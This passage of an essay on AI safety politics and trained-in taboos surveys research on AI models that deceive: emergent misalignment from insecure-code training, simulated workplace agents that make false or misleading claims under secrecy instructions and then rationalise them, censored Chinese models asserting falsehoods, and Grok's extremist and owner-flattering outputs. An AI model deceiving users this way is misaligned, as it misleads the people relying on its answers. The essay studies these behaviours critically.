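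The third claim is the weakest. Democrats controlled the White House when ChatGPT made AI a political issue, so anyone who wanted federal action had to work with them. Democrats also run California and New York, where many AI companies and their investors are based. In a 2024 debate on the EA Forum, *But when all is said and all is done Jefferson has beliefs*, one participant favoured the Democrats because Biden had issued a useful order on AI and Trump had promised to repeal it without offering anything better. Someone could reach that judgement about policy without fearing any taboo.

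The community was also fairly open about party politics. Scott Alexander publicly opposed Trump in 2016 and again in 2024, in the Astral Codex Ten post *ACX Endorses Harris, Oliver, Or Stein*. *The case for contributing to the 2024 US election* (2024) asked effective altruists for time and money and discussed how groups working to elect Democrats could be more effective. Since about three-quarters of effective altruists are on the left or centre-left, more openness about politics would probably have made the movement look even more Democratic.

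Ngo could say that he meant fear of right-wing ideas in particular. If that fear kept conservatives out, the field would have had few people whom Republican officials trusted when Trump returned to power. This is plausible, and it's a good argument for hiring conservatives. But as several of Ngo's critics pointed out, it doesn't follow that the field should have talked about race and IQ.

One critic wrote that libertarians, national security hawks and far-right bloggers known as neoreactionaries had been part of rationalist discussions from the beginning. In this critic's view, someone who wanted to include neglected kinds of conservatives would hire religious conservatives or populists like Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, rather than people interested in race and IQ. Another critic thought genetic explanations of racial differences were so unpopular that even Trump's movement avoided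 them. Oliver Habryka disagreed with the harshest descriptions of Ngo and thought Ngo's opinions were milder than those of about 35% of Americans. Habryka may be right about Ngo's politics overall, but this doesn't show that many conservatives want AI researchers to discuss the genetics of intelligence.

Conservative critics of AI talk about other things. Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have campaigned to protect children and workers from technology companies. Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck signed a 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until the public wants it and scientists agree that it is safe. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ban on state AI laws from Trump's budget bill. Leicht suggests in *The Devil You Know* that Trump's allies in the technology industry didn't fight harder to keep the ban because they usually win when few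 people are paying attention, and by then many people were.

Republican voters are about as wary of AI as Democrats. Pew found in 2025 that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about its growing use. Gallup found the same year that 79% of Republicans and 88% of Democrats wanted rules on AI safety and data security, even if the rules slowed development. In 2026, *The 2028 presidential primaries could be crucial for AI outcomes* described the public as still far more concerned than optimistic. If the field alienated Trump's supporters, they were mainly officials and donors, and many Republican voters may still listen.

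Forecasts of how Trump's government would treat AI risk have had mixed results. Hyperdimensional's *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* argued that Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. In December 2024 Jon Askonas, a politics professor well connected among Washington conservatives, told the journalist Timothy B. Lee that existential risk would not be one of the new administration's priorities. Askonas looked right at first. But in 2026 a commenter replying to Ngo said that Anthropic's Mythos model had frightened Trump into starting to restrict AI, and that members of both parties were sponsoring safety legislation. The commenter concluded that AI safety was in a reasonably good position, but probably not for long, because the subject was likely to become partisan by 2028.

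The field has already started to seek support from both parties. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which is led by a former Republican congressman and a former Democratic one and supports candidates from both parties. This could help because, as Bristow and colleagues explain, a group is more likely to have "surprising validators" when people's opinions don't all follow party lines. These are people whose support for an idea makes others on their own side take it seriously. Bannon can do this for AI safety among Trump's supporters much better than an alignment researcher who has taken an interest in IQ.

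### How the dismissed forecasts turned out

AI safety researchers' best claim to credibility is that they expected dramatic progress in AI when most people did not. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events, missed by the most. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd, who was more optimistic than most, had predicted that AI would score 32% on a difficult mathematics benchmark by the end of the year, but it had reached 94% by September.

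These results count against people who dismissed fast AI progress as science fiction. But they concern revenue and test scores, and someone can predict both correctly while being wrong about the danger. Company leaders did well on these forecasts, and many of them are less worried about extinction than Yudkowsky is. A forecast that AI will kill everyone is also hard to score, because nobody would be alive to score it if it came true.

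People in the field who were right about one thing were often wrong about another. According to Ngo, Christiano was right that AI would improve gradually, while Yudkowsky expected a much more sudden jump. Dario Amodei and Jan Leike saw earlier than nearly everyone how far language models could go, but both expected human-level AI by now. Seeing a problem early also doesn't make someone good at solving it. A commenter on *The AI people have been right a lot* could not name a single alignment breakthrough by two of the field's best-known organisations.

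Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, is an even clearer example of someone whose insight into AI didn't carry over to politics. In June 2024 he published a 165-page essay that predicted rapid progress in AI and a huge expansion in computing power, and argued that the American government would take over the leading AI projects. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found substantial support for the forecasts about technology and infrastructure, but found that most of the predicted political changes had not happened or had reversed.

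Ngo is more hopeful that insight carries over. He suggests that people who are right about AI risk may also be more likely to be right about other things, and gives this as one reason for researchers to take their own choices seriously. There is probably a small effect of this kind. Suppose half of the people who champion unpopular claims have good judgement and are right 30% of the time, while the other half are right 10% of the time. An unpopular claim from one of these people, picked at random, has a 20% chance of being true. If it turns out to be true, there is a 75% chance that the person has good judgement, but their next unpopular claim is still only 25% likely to be true.

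The improvement is even smaller when they make claims about another subject. If good judgement about AI has only a one-in-five chance of carrying over to genetics, being right about AI raises the probability of their unpopular claim about genetics from 12% to 13%. We also hear about the people whose strange predictions came true, while hardly anyone remembers the thousands who were just as confident about something else and were wrong.

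These numbers are invented, and a reader who already knows the evidence on a subject should rely on that instead. Someone who has studied the adoption studies and polygenic scores learns almost nothing more about the cause of racial IQ gaps from hearing that a LessWrong user bought Nvidia shares in 2016. How often the same people had been right about other disputed questions in genetics would be a better guide to how far to trust rationalists on this one, but nobody has compiled that record.

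## Taboos trained into AI models

A forum can decline to host a discussion of race and IQ, but people will ask chatbots about it, and a chatbot has to respond in some way. AI companies therefore have to decide how their models should handle taboo claims, and some safety researchers study how those decisions affect the models.

### Refusing, abstaining and denying

If a user asks whether genes explain the gap in average IQ scores between Black and White Americans, a model might refuse to discuss the question. It might set out the evidence and mention that most geneticists who have addressed the question reject a genetic explanation, without giving its own view. Or it might say that average scores don't differ, even though it reports the gap accurately when asked about test scores in another context.

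Only the denial misleads the user. The refusal is unhelpful but contains nothing false, and the summary of the evidence is often the best answer. Researchers who study deception distinguish between these responses. For example, *Telling FIBS* (2026) uses a language model to classify answers about sensitive Chinese political topics as truthful, deceptive or refused, and excludes the refusals.

A researcher who calls a model's false answer dishonest also has to show that the model can produce the true one, since the model may be wrong because it never encountered the evidence.

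*Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) distinguishes between refusals that protect users from harm and refusals that censor politics. A model may use the same polite sentence to turn down a request for bomb-making instructions and a question about a massacre, so the wording of a refusal doesn't reveal its purpose.

### How a model learns what to avoid

Developers first train a language model to predict a huge quantity of text, which they filter to remove material such as pornography and personal details. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, point out that the same filters can remove a historical event or a political opinion, and that Chinese companies use lists of forbidden keywords to do this. Filtering mostly leaves a model without the removed information. Western models also censor some answers when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, even though their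 developers didn't intend it, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the available text.

Human ratings come later, through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters usually choose between two answers. Suppose a model starts out giving an accurate answer about test scores 70% of the time and a soothing denial 30% of the time, and raters prefer the denial in four comparisons out of five. In the standard mathematical treatment of this method:

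new odds of a denial = old odds × (raters' odds of preferring it)^(1/β)

Here β measures how firmly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. The old odds of denying the gap are 30 to 70, and the raters' odds are 4 to 1. The trained model denies the gap 63% of the time if β is 1 and 87% of the time if β is 0.5. Accuracy doesn't appear in the formula, so it matters only if raters notice and reward it. Raters who enjoyed provocative claims about race would be just as effective at teaching a model to make them.

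Companies also use written rules. In Anthropic's "constitutional" method, a model criticises and revises its own answers using a list of principles, and further training favours answers that fit them better. OpenAI teaches models to reason about a written policy before they answer. A rule against demeaning any group could teach a model to add context, to hedge everything, or to deny that a gap exists, depending on which answers the training rewards. Ball and Hackemann note that rewriting rules is much easier for a company than collecting new ratings. Changing the hidden instructions at the start of each conversation is easier still.

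Outsiders often can't tell which of these methods made a model avoid a topic. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) uses the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 to distinguish censorship in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, from censorship by external filters. Anyone can download R1's weights and run them without those filters. When the security company CrowdStrike did so, the model still refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. In some cases, it wrote a detailed plan for the code before refusing.

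### The honesty-spillover hypothesis

Richard Ngo worries that developers might reproduce human self-deception about taboos in AI systems. His worry suggests the testable hypothesis that training a model to deny an awkward truth makes it less honest about other things. Zack M. Davis fears a similar spread of distortion among people.

DeTure (2026), in *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, analysed 4,595 conversations with 115 models. In each conversation, the model first had to choose a creative writing prompt purely for its own enjoyment and later answered questions about its experience of the task. Models that began by denying they had preferences went on to deny having experiences in 52 to 63% of conversations, compared with 10 to 16% for the others. DeTure concludes that if companies train a model to misreport its own states, nobody should trust its reports about its intentions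 or its safety.

The data don't test that conclusion, because both questions were about the model's inner life. The model's denials that it has feelings may also have been true.

The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 similarly warns that training even a narrow behaviour can change a model's broader understanding of itself. One example is a rule to recommend professional help whenever someone raises an emotional subject. A model that followed this rule even when doing so didn't help the person might learn that it cares more about protecting itself than about the people it talks to.

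A direct test would start with a model that answers questions about some taboo subject correctly. Researchers would make four copies and train each differently:

1. The first learns to give false answers about the taboo subject.
2. The second learns to say openly that it won't discuss the subject.
3. The third learns false answers about something nobody minds discussing, such as the boiling points of metals.
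4. The fourth gets the same amount of training on ordinary, accurate answers.

The researchers would then question all four copies about unrelated subjects, sometimes giving them a reason to lie. If the first copy contradicted what it otherwise reports as true more often than the fourth did, that would support the hypothesis. If the two did equally well across several models, the hypothesis would be wrong, or the effect too small to matter much. If the third copy became as dishonest as the first, the falsehoods would be causing the dishonesty and the taboo would be irrelevant. If the second copy did worse than the fourth, that would mean even openly declining to discuss a topic does harm.

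Researchers would need about 3,800 answers from each copy to detect a rise in lying from 10% to 12%, and they would have to repeat the training several times because its effects vary. The most similar published experiments all lack some part of this design.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious or domineering answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, which the original model never did. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. This result makes the spillover hypothesis plausible, but insecure code is harmful in a way that a polite denial is not.

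In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) used much milder material. They trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions with dry, defensible, right-leaning answers that mentioned no parties or politicians. The model's answers moved to the right on subjects such as criminal justice and the environment, while its score on a mathematics test barely changed. Training on left-leaning answers to the same questions moved it to the left. Showing the original model a few of the examples, without training it, produced a smaller shift in the same direction.

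When asked about Charles Murray's research, one right-leaning version of the model replied that genetic differences explain about 70 to 80% of the gap between Black and White IQ scores. No such estimate has scientific support, and the original model had been dismissive of the research. The fine-tuning data contained nothing about race, so a company that fine-tunes a model for financial advice could change the model's answers about IQ without knowing it.

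Training on right-leaning economics probably weakened the model's general caution as well as shifting its politics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the original model scored 0.09 for extreme answers to questions designed to elicit hard-right views and 0.11 for those designed to elicit hard-left views. The trained model was more extreme in both directions, scoring 0.28 and 0.31.

Graham and colleagues measured opinions rather than honesty, and they found that other training affected opinions on a taboo claim. The spillover hypothesis is about the effects of training on the taboo claim itself.

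In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on wrong mathematics, bad medical advice or insecure code. They then measured its honesty with MASK, which tests whether a model contradicts its own earlier answer when it has a reason to lie. In one part of the test, training on wrong mathematics reduced the honesty score from 56.9 to 34.3, and training on bad medical advice reduced it from 55.1 to 38.0. In another part, training on wrong mathematics raised the score.

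A second test gave weaker results. The untrained model was deceptive 26.9% of the time, compared with 34.5% after training on severely wrong medical advice and 26.8% after training on severely insecure code. When Hu and colleagues mixed bad medical answers into ordinary training data, a mixture with 30% bad answers produced more deception than one with 50%. Narrow training on falsehoods can clearly damage honesty, but these results are too erratic to predict how much harm a particular falsehood would do.

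*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that emergent misalignment transfers more strongly to prompts that share the training data's task than to those that share its subject. If that also applies to taboos, which nobody has tested, a model trained to give false answers to awkward factual questions might be more likely to mislead people about other facts than to write a biased story about race.

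A taboo might also spread error without making a model dishonest. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a larger Llama model on thousands of invented documents that supported a false claim, such as that people normally bake cakes at 450°F. The model used the wrong temperature in software it wrote for an oven, and kept defending it when another model argued against it. The training was less effective for claims that contradicted basic science. A model trained to accept a false law of gravity used it in physics problems, but could identify the mistake when asked to criticise a passage that stated it.

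Training a model on a plausible falsehood about human groups might also lead it to wrong conclusions about education or medicine. Researchers looking only for lies would miss these errors, because the model's answers would match what it had learned.

### A rule of silence under pressure

An experiment from November 2026 shows how an instruction to keep quiet can lead to deception. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) simulated a company in which AI agents assigned work on behalf of four employees. Two employees had privately refused to work with a colleague called Bob after repeated harassment, but one of them had to do so. Their agents could read the private messages, and other agents kept asking them why they wouldn't accept the task with Bob.

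The experiment used seven models that anyone can download, with 140 of these agents at each of three levels of secrecy:

| Instruction about private information | Revealed that Bob was the reason | Made a false claim | Misled using only true statements | Did not deceive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 21% | 38% | 38% |
| Moderate | 29% | 29% | 47% | 20% |
| Strict | 1% | 28% | 41% | 21% |

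Some agents declined to give a reason. Far more often, agents gave a misleading one, usually by presenting something true as if it were why they objected. Others made false claims, such as that an employee was especially well suited to the other task. Under the moderate instruction, 41 agents made false claims, and 20 of them had acknowledged the falsehood in their written reasoning. Of those 20, 18 went on to dismiss the doubt in that reasoning, and 12 ended by treating the false claim as true. This looks a lot like the self-deception Ngo worries about, although a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

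Agents didn't make fewer false claims when the strict version also included an instruction never to lie. False claims made without first acknowledging the problem rose from 9 to 16 per 100 agents, though Taraz and colleagues describe this as a small effect.

The agents were following instructions for one task, so the experiment doesn't show that training a model to keep quiet would change its behaviour elsewhere. They also had a reason to lie, since a good excuse might keep their employee away from Bob. A chatbot that declines to give an opinion on race and IQ has no comparable reason, but it will need a true explanation if a user presses it on why it declined.

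### Models that censor Chinese politics

Chinese language models offer a more natural test, because their developers trained them to avoid real political subjects. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) asked two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models 90 questions about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests and the treatment of Uyghurs. They compared the answers with more than 1,500 facts they had taken from an uncensored model and checked.

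The Qwen models refused some questions, evaded others and answered others falsely. They sometimes answered correctly, so they must have learned the facts. Across ten answers to each question, one model correctly reported 26% of the facts. Casademunt and colleagues trained a copy of it to be more honest in general, without using any material about these subjects, and the copy reported 73%. The researchers had chosen questions that often produced falsehoods, so these figures don't show how often the models mislead ordinary users.

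When the researchers showed a model its own answers but attributed them to another model, it identified the false ones almost as accurately as an uncensored model did. Training had changed the models' answers on these subjects without erasing their ability to recognise the truth, which counts against the idea that a trained taboo must corrupt a model's knowledge. But when the researchers asked the models directly whether their last answer had been inaccurate, one of the two said yes more often after true answers than after false ones.

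To test the spillover hypothesis, Casademunt and colleagues would have needed to compare the Qwen models with otherwise identical uncensored ones on unrelated subjects, which they didn't do. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) came closer. The company gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1 and varied irrelevant details about the customer. Without such details, 19% of the programs had security flaws. When the customer was described as an industrial control system in Tibet, 27.2% did.

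CrowdStrike suggested that political training might have taught the model to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something bad, and that this association might have lowered the quality of its code. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspected that CrowdStrike had picked a striking result, and the arithmetic supports his suspicion. CrowdStrike tested 121 combinations of details, with 250 programs for each. If both percentages come from samples of that size, chance alone would produce an increase this large once or twice among 120 comparisons. CrowdStrike did report statistically significant effects for several political terms, but it published few of the other rates.

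The effect, if real, appeared when a prompt mentioned a politically sensitive subject. Without such a mention, R1's code was almost as secure as that of a Western model, which had flaws in 16% of its programs. This is only weak evidence against a general spillover, because a model that writes secure code may still give dishonest answers.

### How companies measure even-handedness

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test of about 500 questions on 100 topics, with wording that ranges from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. Another model checks the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, expressing political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without a good reason. OpenAI found about 30% less bias in its GPT-5 models than in their predecessors. Strongly worded liberal questions produced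 the most biased answers.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use showed any political bias. Most responses in ordinary use had nothing to do with politics, so the figure is weak evidence of how the model handles a question about race.

A month later, Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) reported results from 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair approaching one topic from opposite political sides. A model scored well if it helped both sides equally. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. All five companies have since released more capable models. Anthropic acknowledged that there is no agreed definition of political bias, and that other measures might give quite different results.

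Treating two sides equally is a good standard for helping users write persuasive essays, but a poor one for factual questions on which the evidence favours one side. A model that described the hereditarian hypothesis and its rejection as equally well supported could score highly on even-handedness while misinforming the user. A grader can also score evasive answers as balanced. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, acting as grader, sometimes passed answers that sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

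Another approach is to ask users. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, Andrew Hall and two co-authors found that people overwhelmingly perceived a left-leaning slant in some of the most popular models. A small change to the instructions made many models seem more neutral. But people may perceive an accurate answer as slanted if they dislike it.

The companies' written rules put more weight on accuracy than these scores do. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says they should treat no topic as inherently off limits and should explain how much support each view has. Anthropic's constitution asks Claude not to volunteer opinions on divisive political issues, but says this reticence is for questions on which informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so, even if some people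 won't like it.

### Grok and the pursuit of truth

Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023 with the stated aim of building an AI that seeks the truth as far as possible, and he has often complained that rival models are too politically correct. In early July 2025, xAI instructed its Grok chatbot not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Within days, Grok praised Hitler on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and insinuated that people with Jewish surnames were behind anti-White activism.

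xAI deleted posts, removed the instruction and apologised. It blamed an update, active for 16 hours, that had told Grok to be unafraid of offending people and to match the tone of the posts it was answering. Grok had therefore copied extremist users. None of this involved a suppressed finding that a more timid model would have hidden. Grok had learned to sound like someone who defies taboos, which takes no evidence at all.

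Two months earlier, Grok's replies about unrelated subjects had included claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said an employee had changed Grok's instructions without permission, while Ball and Hackemann say the model was deliberately realigned to promote Musk's agenda. In November 2025, Grok's answers described Musk as fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Uren found this funny but wondered how far to trust Grok on subjects that affect Musk's interests.

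That same month, Anthropic published an even-handedness score of 96% for Grok 4. A model can treat Democrats and Republicans equally and still give flattering answers about its owner, so a company needs other tests to show that its model is truth-seeking.

### What governments require

The American executive order of July 2025 against "woke AI" requires language models bought by federal agencies to be truthful, acknowledge uncertainty and be ideologically neutral. But it also calls diversity, equity and inclusion a dogma that models must not favour, and lists ideas such as unconscious bias and systemic racism among its concerns. Some of these ideas include empirical claims, so a company that wants federal contracts has a reason to make its models cautious about those claims, whatever the evidence shows.

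In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies how to apply the order. Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and new contracts had to require compliance. Vendors mostly have to supply documents about how their models work and give users a way to report bad answers, which is much less burdensome than having officials approve the answers. Fortune (2025) discussed Anthropic's work on even-handedness in the context of the administration's campaign, which suggests political pressure can also encourage useful measurement.

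China's rules for generative AI services offered to the public are far stricter. Since August 2023, these services have had to uphold "core socialist values" and avoid content that might incite people to subvert the state. According to Ball and Hackemann, regulators reportedly require companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

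Chinese companies can't satisfy regulators by training their models to refuse everything. Under a 2024 technical standard, models should refuse no more than 5% of a separate set of questions, which covers subjects such as China's political system and history. Companies therefore have to train their models to give acceptable answers on these subjects. When the acceptable answer is false, such a rule favors models that assert it over models that refuse to answer, and under the spillover hypothesis it is asserting the falsehood that is dangerous.

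### When reticence is honest

Many people think a model should usually keep its opinions on contested subjects to itself. One character trait Anthropic has used in training is the belief that it isn't Claude's place to influence people's views on sensitive topics. A popular chatbot can repeat a mistake to far more people than a human adviser could. If a million people ask it about race and IQ and it misstates the evidence in 2% of its answers, it misinforms 20,000 of them. The experiment by Graham and colleagues gives companies another reason for caution, because a model's answers on this subject can change after training on something that seems unrelated.

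A model can keep an opinion private and still be completely honest. Anthropic's constitution allows Claude to decline to share a view while acknowledging that it has one, much as a doctor might decline to tell patients how to vote. The user then knows that the model is withholding something and can look elsewhere.

Scale makes false denials worse too. If a model's answers to a million people deny that there is a gap in test scores, everyone who believes them is misled, and those who later find the data may stop trusting the model's explanation of the cause. They may even conclude that the company was hiding proof of the hereditarian hypothesis. They would have much less reason to think so if the answers had reported the gap and explained why heritability within groups doesn't reveal its cause.
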